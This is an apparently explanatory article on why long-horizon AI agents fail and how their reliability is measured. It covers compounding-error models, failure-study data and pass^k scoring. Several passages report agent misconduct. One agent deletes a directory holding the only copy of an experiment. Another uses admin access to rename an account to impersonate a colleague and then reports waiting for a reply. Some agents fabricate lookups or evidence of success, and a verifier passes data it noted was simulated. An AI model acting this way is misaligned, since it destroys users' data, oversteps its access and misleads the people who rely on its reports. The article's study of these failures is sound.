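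A more basic objection is that longer tasks may simply be harder. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes treating a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess player's rating, and finds that this explains the data about as well as a constant hazard. In this model, agents fail more often on longer tasks because those tasks are harder, not because the risk of failure accumulates along the way. In the simplest version, an agent with horizon $h$ solves a task of length $t$ with probability $h/(h+t)$. An agent with a one-hour horizon then solves a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks, where the half-life model gives a quarter and a sixteenth.

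Nguyen and Fithian's fitted curve doesn't match a constant hazard either. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly equally difficult for AIs. Under a constant hazard, an agent with a 10-minute half-life should solve 87% of 2-minute tasks but 12.5% of 30-minute ones. Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible models also predicted held-out results better than METR's straight-line relationship on all 12 measures they used.

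So METR's curves are good evidence of which tasks agents can do, but weak evidence of how errors build up from step to step. The horizon estimates are also imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the horizons' doubling time hardly changes when the human data are treated differently, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

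In May 2026 METR added an early measurement of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), comes with a new set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse on work that required judgment. AIs also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. A time horizon measured on coding tasks is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will do work that can't be checked automatically.

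### An experiment with four task lengths

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested the effect of length more directly in *Beyond pass@1*. They gave 10 open-weight models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks were split evenly into four groups by how long they would take a person: short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30), long (30 to 120) and very long (over 120). The models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, for a total of 23,392 runs. In the plain ReAct scaffold, average success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium, 50.5% on long and 52.1% on very long ones.

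The paper concludes that success falls faster than $p^N$ would predict. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. The paper treats a long task as four short ones, which predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴ = 33% on long tasks, but the model's actual rate was 22.2%.

The paper's own averages suggest the opposite. Raising 76.3% to the fourth power gives 34%, far below the models' actual average of 50.5%. Part of that gap arises because averaging the scores first lowers the prediction. For example, two models at 95% and 55% average 75%, whose fourth power is 32%, but their separate predictions average 45%. Raising each model's score to the fourth power and then averaging gives about 46%, still below 50.5%. Eight of the ten models scored above their own predictions, some only narrowly, while Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air scored below theirs. Mistral's 24B model had a predicted score of 30% and an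 actual score of 63%.

Treating each medium task as two short ones gives the claim a little support. The predicted success rates average 62%, compared with the observed 59.8%, and six of the ten models fall below their predictions. Success therefore drops quickly at first and then levels off, which does not fit faster-than-geometric decay.

The paper attributes success rates below $p^N$ to confused agents persisting in their errors. But $p^N$ already assumes that every error is fatal, so a failure to recover can't push the success rate below it. The rate can fall below $p^N$ only if first errors become more likely, for example because the steps are harder. The paper's results for GLM-4.5 Air suggest that this happens, since the share of runs that ended before completing even the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones.

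The time a task takes a person is also a poor measure of how many steps an agent needs. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. When Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit for completed subtasks, the average score on software tasks fell from 0.90 for short tasks to 0.44 for very long ones, while the average on document tasks fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The factor of four is therefore a convention, and a different factor would change every prediction above.

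### Adding recovery

An agent that misreads a fare class can still reread the booking before it charges the card. Wang and colleagues include this possibility in a model with three states. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed for good. At each step a clean run becomes contaminated with probability $q$. A contaminated run recovers with probability $r$, fails with probability $b$, and otherwise stays contaminated. If $c_t$ and $x_t$ are the chances that the run is clean or contaminated after $t$ steps, then

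$$c_{t+1} = (1-q)\,c_t + r\,x_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = q\,c_t + (1-r-b)\,x_t,$$

and the remainder, $1 - c_t - x_t$, is the chance that it has failed.

In the airline example, contamination is the mistaken belief that a ticket is economy class, and failure is a charge or change that the agent can't undo.

A run that has lasted a long time settles into a steady hazard, which equals 1 minus the largest eigenvalue of the two-by-two matrix of coefficients in these equations. With the paper's illustrative values of $q$ = 0.03 and $b$ = 0.05, that eigenvalue is the larger root of

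$$x^2 - (1.92 - r)\,x + (0.9215 - r) = 0.$$

| Recovery rate $r$ | Long-run hazard per step | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 11% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.0055 | 59% | 53% |
| 0.8 | 0.0017 | 84% | 82% |

The agent makes errors at the same rate in every row. If it never recovers from an error, its chance of finishing with no uncorrected errors is 0.97¹⁰⁰, which is $p^N$ for an agent that gets each of 100 steps right 97% of the time. If it catches a fifth of its uncorrected errors at each step, it finishes with none about half the time.

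A contaminated run eventually either recovers or fails, and it fails with probability $b/(r+b)$, so the hazard is roughly $qb/(r+b)$. Without recovery ($r = 0$), every error is eventually fatal. At $r = 0.2$, only one in five is. To get the same hazard without recovery, the agent would have to make errors about five and a half times less often. Raising $r$ from 0 to 0.2 reduces the hazard much more than raising it from 0.2 to 0.8.

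Lowering $b$ also helps, and a designer may find it easier to do. If the agent must show the customer the flight and the total before it charges the card, fewer errors become irreversible. With $r$ = 0.2, lowering $b$ from 0.05 to 0.01 cuts the long-run hazard from 0.0055 to 0.0013.

These numbers are invented to show how the model behaves. A fixed $r$ is optimistic if the agent doesn't notice its mistake, because rereading the same context may not reveal it, however many times the agent does so. A run that ends contaminated isn't a failure under the model's definition, but the customer may still have the wrong fee.

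### What the formula is good for

The formula $p^N$ is a poor forecast of how often an agent will succeed. Recovery and clustered errors raise the real success rate, harder late steps lower it, and nobody knows in advance which effect will be larger. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict long-run reliability.

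The formula is still useful for setting a target. If the airline plans a 40-step process for group bookings and wants 95% of runs to succeed, each step must succeed about 99.87% of the time, assuming that nothing catches errors. If the best model it can buy gets each step right 99% of the time, its error rate is about eight times too high, and rewording the prompt is unlikely to close that gap. The airline would do better to remove steps, add a check before the payment, or have several model calls vote on the hard steps.

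Multiplying the per-step success rates also gives a baseline to compare with measured results. At 99% per step, 40 steps should succeed 67% of the time. If the airline measures 85%, the agent is probably repairing some of its errors, or the errors cluster in the same runs. If it measures 50%, some steps are harder than the ones it tested, or the agent gets worse as the context fills. The airline should then look at the steps where the failed runs first went wrong.

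## How one early error spoils a whole run

Suppose the airline agent mistakes a basic economy ticket for an economy ticket at step 1, then charges $90 for a change that the rules forbid. Every later step is correct given the ticket type in the context, but relies on the error from step 1.

An early mistake could also do harm through self-conditioning. With one mistake in its context, the model may become more likely to make new ones that don't follow from it, such as getting the date of the new flight wrong.

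### Self-conditioning

The best evidence for self-conditioning comes from a very simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). Each model received a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word in a list. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Because the model had all the knowledge it needed in the dictionary and was given the plan through the words, it could fail only in carrying out the plan.

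Sinha and colleagues' measure, turn accuracy, counts only new errors, not those carried over from earlier turns. Suppose a model is keeping a running total in which "river" is worth 14 and "chair" is worth −9. The correct totals are 14 and then 5. If the model answers 15 and then 6, the second turn counts as correct because the model properly subtracted 9 from its previous total.

All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy fell as the turns went by, though a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce the same result.

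Accuracy could have dropped because the context had grown longer, or because it now contained the model's own wrong answers. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers are correct, any drop since turn 1 comes from length. Any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises comes from the errors, since the length stays the same. They found that both length and earlier errors lowered accuracy.

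With a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in that history rose. Sinha and colleagues conjecture that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a transcript full of mistakes with another mistake. This would explain why larger models, which are better at picking up patterns from their context, are affected too.

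Reasoning before answering stopped earlier errors from lowering later accuracy. The Qwen3 "thinking" models, trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning first, were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the earlier error rate, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step wasn't enough. The thinking models didn't refer back to their earlier answers, and in this task they don't need to, because all the words are still in the context and they can add them up again. An airline agent can reread a booking in the same way, but it can't recheck what a customer agreed to in a conversation that the scaffold has since cut down to a summary.

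Two simpler remedies had mixed results. Prompting models to recheck the total at every turn helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but then they ran out of context. The Qwen3 thinking models gained very little and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Dropping old turns from the context helped a lot, but only because a running total depends on just the last answer, whereas an airline agent that dropped step 1 would lose the fare class.

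The paper's model scores are now out of date. In 2025, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, while large models that answered without reasoning could add no more than six. The gap between answering directly and reasoning first probably matters more today than the individual scores.

It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters in real agents. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that self-conditioning resembled about 20% of the failures in GAIA (research questions), 33% in WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (a household text game). But they looked for agents that repeated their mistakes or misjudged their progress because of earlier output, and inherited errors can cause the same behaviour. Many agents now run on models that reason before they act,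 so the share of their failures caused by self-conditioning in the strict sense may be lower than these estimates.

### A false belief from start to finish

To follow an inherited error through a run, it helps to have separate words for its stages. Wang and colleagues take theirs from the older field of dependable computing. A fault is a candidate cause of an error. An error is a deviation in the state of the agent or its surroundings. A failure is a violation of what the task requires. When the airline agent misreads the ticket, the misreading is the fault, the word "economy" in its notes is the error, and the $90 charge for a forbidden change is the failure. If the agent rereads the booking before it takes payment, there has been a fault and an error but no failure. (Other researchers often use "error" or "mistake" for the wrong step itself.)

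A spoiled run can still pass its test. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim et al., 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find. The benchmark scored the task as solved, but the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on office work in a simulated software company with a chat system and simulated colleagues. One task was to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository was, copy the repository and start a server. In one run, according to Wang and colleagues, who read the released log, the agent logged into the chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it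 was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed.

Xu and colleagues describe what seems to be the same behaviour and call it a fake shortcut. In their account, however, the agent renamed another user when it couldn't find the right person to ask.

The fault here is the agent's decision to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory. That decision creates one error in the company's user records and another in the agent's context, the false belief that Alex has the question. The false belief causes most of the damage because the agent reuses it at every turn and acts on it by waiting. Waiting would be reasonable if Alex had the question, so the later steps don't look wrong on their own. Two observations in the log were evidence against the belief, but the agent acted on neither. Restoring the agent's context to an earlier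 point would remove the belief but leave the account renamed.

### What 95 failed runs contained

Wang and colleagues then looked for this kind of history in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several model instances share a task. Of these runs, 88 come from Who&When, a dataset that Zhang, Yin and colleagues assembled from the logs of 127 such systems for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). The tasks were mainly research questions and programming.

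For each run, the annotator recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure. In the Who&When runs, this fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through, or at about step 6 of a 33-step run. The visible symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run later. Across all 95 runs, 42% of these faults were wrong decisions by an agent that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as a lookup that the agent reported but never performed, and 11% were observations that the agent misread or dropped.

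In 68 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 32 of these the evidence was already there when the error occurred. Agents didn't use the evidence in 60 of the 68 runs (88%). In 41, an agent had it in its input and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

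An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs. There was some response in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan, but none fully removed the error and only four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the agent repeated the same loop in a slightly different form.

This last result describes what failed recoveries look like, but it can't show how often agents recover. Every run in the sample failed, and the annotator recorded only faults whose effects carried through to the failure. An error that was fully corrected would therefore hardly ever appear in the sample.

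Restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have started again with the same fault. These are judgements from reading the logs, and nobody reran the agents with a restore in place. The estimate that an independent judge reading the unused evidence would have found the error in 74% of runs is also an untested judgement from the logs.

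The results also call for caution because a model, Claude, annotated the runs, with one instance per run and no human check of agreement. In 59% of the Who&When runs, the step it chose as the error's origin was within one step of the one humans had labeled decisive. This is moderate support for its annotations, since the two labels mark slightly different things. The systems studied are also older multi-agent ones, and in 92 runs no action touched a shared or outside service, so the results provide little evidence about errors with outside consequences, such as a charge to someone's card.

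### When the decisive error happens

A much larger study also found that the decisive error comes early, at least in coding. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs of seven models in three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A model drafted the annotations, and people reviewed the full runs and settled every label. The 1,184 failed runs had a median length of 27 steps, and the error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7. The first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16.

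Zhao and colleagues also marked a lock-in point, after which they saw no correct recovery. The median lock-in point was step 12. In half of the runs, lock-in came at most one step after the decisive error, so there was often less time to react than those medians suggest. In a fifth of the runs, more than ten steps separated the two.

In one of these runs, the agent had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, it ran a command to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It began building the whole site in the wrong folder, and no error message appeared until step 23, when it tried to save its work and got an error saying that the folder was not a repository. Running a single command at step 3 to print the current folder would have exposed the mistake.

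In some kinds of task, however, the errors that cause failure often come in the middle or late part of the run. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found this in *TRAJDEBUG*, where they labelled 486 failed runs, 400 from the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench and 86 from a set of long coding tasks. They explain that agents in both settings first gather information, from the user or the code, and only then make the decisions that matter.

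| Study | Failed runs | Tasks | Where the responsible error comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 95 | Research questions, programming | Median 0.18 of the run (Who&When runs) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,184 | Command-line tasks | Median step 7, in runs with a median of 27 steps |
| Qi and colleagues | 486 | Customer service, long coding tasks | Often middle or late |

Part of the difference comes from definitions. Wang and colleagues place the error at the first deviation that led to the failure, which in 37 of the 88 Who&When runs came before the step that people had labelled as decisive. But the kind of task seems to matter too. The airline agent is closest to the customer-service runs, where reasoning accounted for 60.7% of the critical errors, more than any other phase. So the airline shouldn't put all its checks at the start, because the agent may look up the booking and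 the fare rules correctly and still apply the rules wrongly.

### Noticing and recovering

In a study of 2,518 runs, Rahman and colleagues measured how strongly errors cluster. Every step in the software engineering and computer-use runs had a correct-or-incorrect label. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, those rates rose to 40.4% and 58.1%.

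When errors cluster this way, more runs are error-free than if errors were independent. At the software engineering rates, 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, 25% of runs of average length (28 steps) would be error-free. With the measured clustering, the figure is 0.97²⁸ = 43%.

The jump from 3% to 40%, like SWE-agent's failed edits, could have several causes. Researchers can separate such causes by rewriting a run's history, but not from logs alone. Earlier mistakes probably explain a large part of the jump. When Rahman and colleagues had models classify the mistakes, 58% of those in the first third of a run were new, compared with 39% in the last third. The rest were consequences of earlier mistakes.

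After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. The environment seemed to matter more than whether the agent noticed the mistake. In software engineering, agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem. In computer use, they usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues treat these recovery results as directional because they rest on smaller samples. They also found that about 43% of failed runs went wrong gradually, with no single turning point, so one early error is a good explanation for only a little more than half of the failures they studied.

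Zhao and colleagues could compare failed runs with successful ones, which Wang and colleagues could not. Errors were common in both, and 71% of the successful runs recovered from at least one. Signs of an error also appeared about equally often, in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. However, agents acted on at least one such sign in 92% of successful runs, and did so before lock-in in only 37% of failed runs. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the role of attention, because many failed runs locked in before any sign appeared. Still, it fits the finding that agents in failed runs had evidence and didn't use it.

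In 57.9% of Zhao and colleagues' failed runs, the decisive error occurred because the agent misused, forgot or didn't check information that was available to it. In 32.8%, it occurred because the agent lacked the knowledge or skill. The most common single cause, at 30.7%, was a false premise, an assumption about the task or the environment that the agent never checked. The mix of causes may change as tasks get longer. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 3,100 runs on web, operating-system, database and robot tasks, and found that planning errors and forgotten constraints became the main causes of failure on longer tasks.

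Agents rarely stop once a run is lost. Only 18% of the failed runs in Zhao and colleagues' data ended soon after lock-in. In 24%, the agent kept repairing the wrong problem, which accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. In 26%, the agent fabricated evidence of success at some point, and most of this fabrication began at lock-in or later. For the airline, this means the agent's closing message is least trustworthy when a run has failed, which is when staff most need to know what happened.

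### Runs that derail suddenly

Some long runs go well for weeks of simulated time and then collapse over one misunderstanding, rather than declining gradually as the clustering figures might suggest. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine with $500 in starting money and a $2 daily fee. They ordered goods by email, set prices, and had a subagent stock the machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, well above the $844 of the one person who tried the task, but in its worst run it sold nothing.

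The trigger was usually a minor mistake about a delivery. A supplier's email gave an expected date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived. When the subagent reported that there was nothing to stock, many agents looked for some larger explanation, although waiting a few hours would have solved the problem.

In Sonnet's shortest run, goods arrived late, and the agent wrongly concluded that the system had failed and announced that it was closing the business. The simulation kept charging the $2 fee. Because the agent believed the business had closed, it took the fee to be unauthorised and therefore theft, and reported a financial cybercrime to the FBI. When the scaffold prompted it to continue, it answered that the business no longer existed. After the first error, each conclusion followed fairly well from the one before it.

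One run of OpenAI's o3-mini began with the same misunderstanding, but the model then started writing its tool calls as ordinary sentences, which the scaffold couldn't execute. It did this for about 1,300 messages. This looks like self-conditioning, with malformed calls in the context leading to more of them, but nobody tested this by altering the history. Agents rarely recovered, but one running on Gemini 2.0 Flash did. More than 800 messages after giving up, it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock. It then stocked the machine and made some sales.

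Backlund and Petersson argue that full memory didn't cause these collapses. The scaffold passed the model only the most recent 30,000 tokens, far fewer than the models could accept, and Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after it reached that limit. They also report a correlation of only 0.167 between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped, but that figure rests on averages for nine models, too few to rule out even a strong relationship. The models are old now, and *AutoVend* (2026) lists successors to the benchmark, one of which runs for a simulated year. The early transcripts are still useful because they show in unusually complete detail how a false belief grows.

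### Why a failure label doesn't locate the cause

If the airline collects its failed runs, it can sort them with the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), the best-known scheme for this. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST organises 1,642 runs from seven frameworks into 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the scheme to its own agent and briefly defines the modes. For example, in "fail to ask for clarification" the agent proceeds despite ambiguity, and in "incorrect verification" it approves a wrong output.

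Such labels describe symptoms. Wang and colleagues assigned "incorrect verification" to 44 of their runs and then looked at where the trouble had started. It started with a wrong decision in 16 runs, a fabrication in 16, a garbled handoff between agents in 6, a misread observation in 4 and a defective task description in 2. Each needs a different repair. Suppose the airline agent confirms a change that it should have refused. The label would be the same whether it invented the fare class or the main agent passed a subagent the wrong booking. In the first case, the scaffold could require a source for every stored fact. In the second, a better check of the fare class would only confirm the wrong booking's details.

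Naming the responsible agent and step is more specific, but it can also mislead. Wang and colleagues scanned the Who&When logs and found that 26 of the 58 runs (45%) from one hand-built system had ended because the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The dataset's labels attribute 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinator. This finding comes from a plain text search, so it doesn't depend on the model's annotations.

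Automatic diagnosis doesn't reliably find the mistake either. In 2025, the best method that Zhang and colleagues tested named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. Rahman and colleagues later tested six stronger models, and none found the exact first mistake in more than a third of the software engineering or computer-use runs. GPT-5.5 found it in 21.9% of the software engineering runs and came within three steps of it in 48.7%. A small model that Rahman and colleagues trained for this task did better than the larger general-purpose models, so training can improve diagnosis.

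Catching the error during the run is even harder. Zhao and colleagues had a model read only the beginning of each run and judge whether the run was already lost. The model flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in. Giving it the task's requirements, rather than just the task's name, raised the share of lost runs it recognised from 18.2% to 28.8%, since a monitor can't detect that an agent has broken a rule the monitor hasn't been given. A monitor for the airline agent would need the fare rules as well as the log.

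## What reliability means and how it is scored

Monitors catch few failures during a run, so the airline has to learn beforehand how far it can count on its agent. Suppose it tests two agents on many old requests, and each succeeds in 70% of its runs. Agent A always succeeds on the same 70% of the requests and always fails on the other 30%, while Agent B has a 70% chance of success on every request. They have the same average capability but differ in reliability, the degree to which someone can count on an agent to repeat what it has done once.

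Running each request eight times separates them.

| Measure | What it is the chance of | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Success in a single run | 70% | 70% |
| pass@8 | At least one success in eight runs | 70% | 99.99% |
| pass^8 | Success in all eight runs | 70% | 5.8% |

If a task has a chance $\theta$ of success in each run, and the runs are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-\theta)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \theta^k,$$

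and a benchmark averages each measure over its tasks. The second formula is the $p^N$ of the earlier section with whole runs in place of steps. It has to be applied to each task before averaging. Raising the average of 70% to the eighth power gives 5.8% for both agents, which is right for B and badly wrong for A.

Most requests come in only once, so at 1,000 requests a day either agent fails about 300 customers. But the airline can do more about agent A's failures. Once it knows which requests A can't handle, it can send them to staff. It can't do this with agent B, since it has nothing to sort the requests by. B would be the better choice for work that software can check easily, such as code with good tests, because it could try again until the tests pass. The airline can't retry a charge to a customer's card in this way, so B's pass@8 is of little use to it.

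### Estimating the measures from a few runs

Nobody knows $\theta$, so evaluators estimate it from $n$ runs with $c$ successes. The obvious estimate of pass^k is $(c/n)^k$, but for $k$ above 1 it is too high on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the power by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. The unbiased estimators count groups of runs instead:

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

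Say the agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs of one task, and the airline wants to know pass^4. There are 70 ways to pick four of the eight runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 15/70, or 21%. The obvious estimate, 0.75⁴, is 32%. Pass@4 is 100% because only two runs failed, so any four include a success.

### τ-bench and its successors

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, which scores a run by the final state of the database. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt but only about 25% in every one of eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, that 25% would have been 2%. So GPT-4o was partly like agent A: it had a group of tasks that it solved nearly every time.

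Frontier models now routinely solve more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks in one attempt, according to Sierra, which develops the benchmark. In March 2026, Barres and colleagues at Sierra released τ³-bench, which includes corrections to those older tasks and adds a much harder banking domain, described in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek et al., 2026). The agent has to find the bank's rules in 698 documents before it can act on them, and the average task takes 9.5 tool calls. GPT-5.2 had the best results at launch. It solved 25.5% of the tasks in one attempt and, with a different search method, 13.4% in all four attempts (pass^4). Search was only part of the difficulty. When Shi and colleagues put the right documents into the context, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, still solved only 39.7% of the tasks in one attempt and 26.8% in all four.

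Scores have risen since then. Sierra later measured GPT-5.5 at 37.4% on single attempts and 20.6% on pass^4. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent ranking, the leaders at the start of December 2026 were Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. A single score per model doesn't show whether the models now solve more tasks every time or have a better chance of solving any given task.

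*E-Bench* (2026), another test of multi-step tool use, shows a similar gap. The best-performing model, Kimi-K3, solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts and 58.8% all three times. It therefore solved 28.8% of the tasks in some attempts but not others.

### What Thinkingbox's 65% and 25% measure

Microsoft's Thinkingbox has the most repeats of these tests. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran it on 18 models in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Thinkingbox has 507 tasks in retail, hotel booking, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consultancy. Each attempt starts from the same records, and a simulated user gives further facts only when the agent asks. The scorer compares the final records with the correct ones and fails the run if any change is missing, wrong or extra. In 30 tasks, it also checks what the agent told the user.

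Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives an example of why the records matter. An agent told a traveller that it had added a request for a quiet room, but the booking's special requests field was still empty. Failures that look like successes are common. Li and colleagues re-examined 79,853 failed runs and found that in 81% of them the agent had made at least one tool call meant to change a record and had ended the conversation normally, so anyone judging by those two signs would have passed them.

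Microsoft's headline figures are for GPT-5.4, which attempted each of 507 tasks 20 times. It succeeded in 65.36% of the 10,140 runs. Under the repeated-run measure, which counts only tasks where all 20 runs succeeded, it scored 25.25% (128 tasks). It had mixed results on 334 tasks and never succeeded on the other 45.

In their updated paper, Li and colleagues report 30.62% as GPT-5.4's pass^20, with the same counts of tasks. The percentage differs because they replaced the unbiased estimator, which gives no credit for a task with a single failure in 20 runs, with $(c/n)^k$, which counts a task with 19 successes as 0.95²⁰ = 36% of a task. But their figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.53%, is the share of tasks it passed every time (241 of 507), so the two percentages aren't comparable, though the counts of tasks are.

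| Model | Runs that succeeded | Tasks always passed | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are about the closest real examples of agents A and B. Their success rates differ by one point, but Astra had the same outcome in all 20 runs on 75% of the tasks, compared with 20% for Kimi-K3. The airline might well prefer Astra to GPT-5.4 too, despite Astra's lower success rate, because Astra passed all 20 runs on nearly twice as many tasks. But that advantage is useful only if the airline can tell in advance which requests Astra will handle reliably. Passing all 20 runs also doesn't prove much about the next thousand, since an agent with a 95% success rate would do so about a third of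 the time.

Some of the inconsistency comes from the simulated user, which words its replies differently from run to run and sometimes invents details. An automatic audit flagged 10.4% of its replies to GPT-5.4 as unsupported by the facts it had been given, compared with 1.7% of its replies to Claude Opus 5. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they sampled, so the true rates are uncertain, but unsupported replies could explain part of GPT-5.4's many mixed results.

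### Four dimensions of reliability

Pass^k records only success and failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. It divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measures these with twelve metrics that run from 0 to 1.

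Consistency is whether repeated runs of a task turn out alike. For outcomes, if $c$ of a task's $n$ runs succeed, the task scores

$$\left(\frac{2c}{n}-1\right)^2,$$

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five of its runs agree, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task whose runs didn't all agree. As Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains, it used an estimate of the variance that was too large by a factor of $K/(K-1)$ for $K$ runs, which made the score of any mixed task negative, and the formula then replaced negative scores with zero. Four readers spotted the mistake. The corrected score is smooth, but it is generous when there are few runs. An agent that succeeded or failed by the toss of a coin would average $1/K$, or 0.2 over five runs, rather than 0.

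Three more metrics compare how the agent worked across runs. The first compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs. The second compares the order of actions by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. If the airline agent takes the same five actions in two runs, but reads the fare rules before the booking in one run and after it in the other, it scores 1 for the types of action and 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 for their order. The third metric is $e^{-v}$, where $v$ is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for cost, time and other resources. If $v$ is 0.5, the score is 0.61.

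Robustness is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps when conditions change, such as when tools fail, data formats change or someone rephrases the instructions. If the agent solves 80% of the tasks normally and 68% with rephrased instructions, it scores 68/80 = 0.85. The score is capped at 1, even if accuracy rises.

Predictability concerns the agent's stated confidence. An agent is well calibrated if, among the runs where it says it is 80% sure, about 80% succeed. To score this, Rabanser and colleagues sort the $N$ runs into groups of similar confidence and calculate

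$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1-\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar y_b-\bar c_b\big|,$$

where group $b$ has $n_b$ runs, a success rate of $\bar y_b$ and an average confidence of $\bar c_b$. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score, $1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(c_i-y_i)^2$, combines the two by comparing each confidence $c_i$ with the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 or 0.

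Suppose two agents each succeed in 70 of 100 runs. One always reports 70% confidence, while the other reports 95% after every success and 30% after every failure.

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 95% or 30% | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

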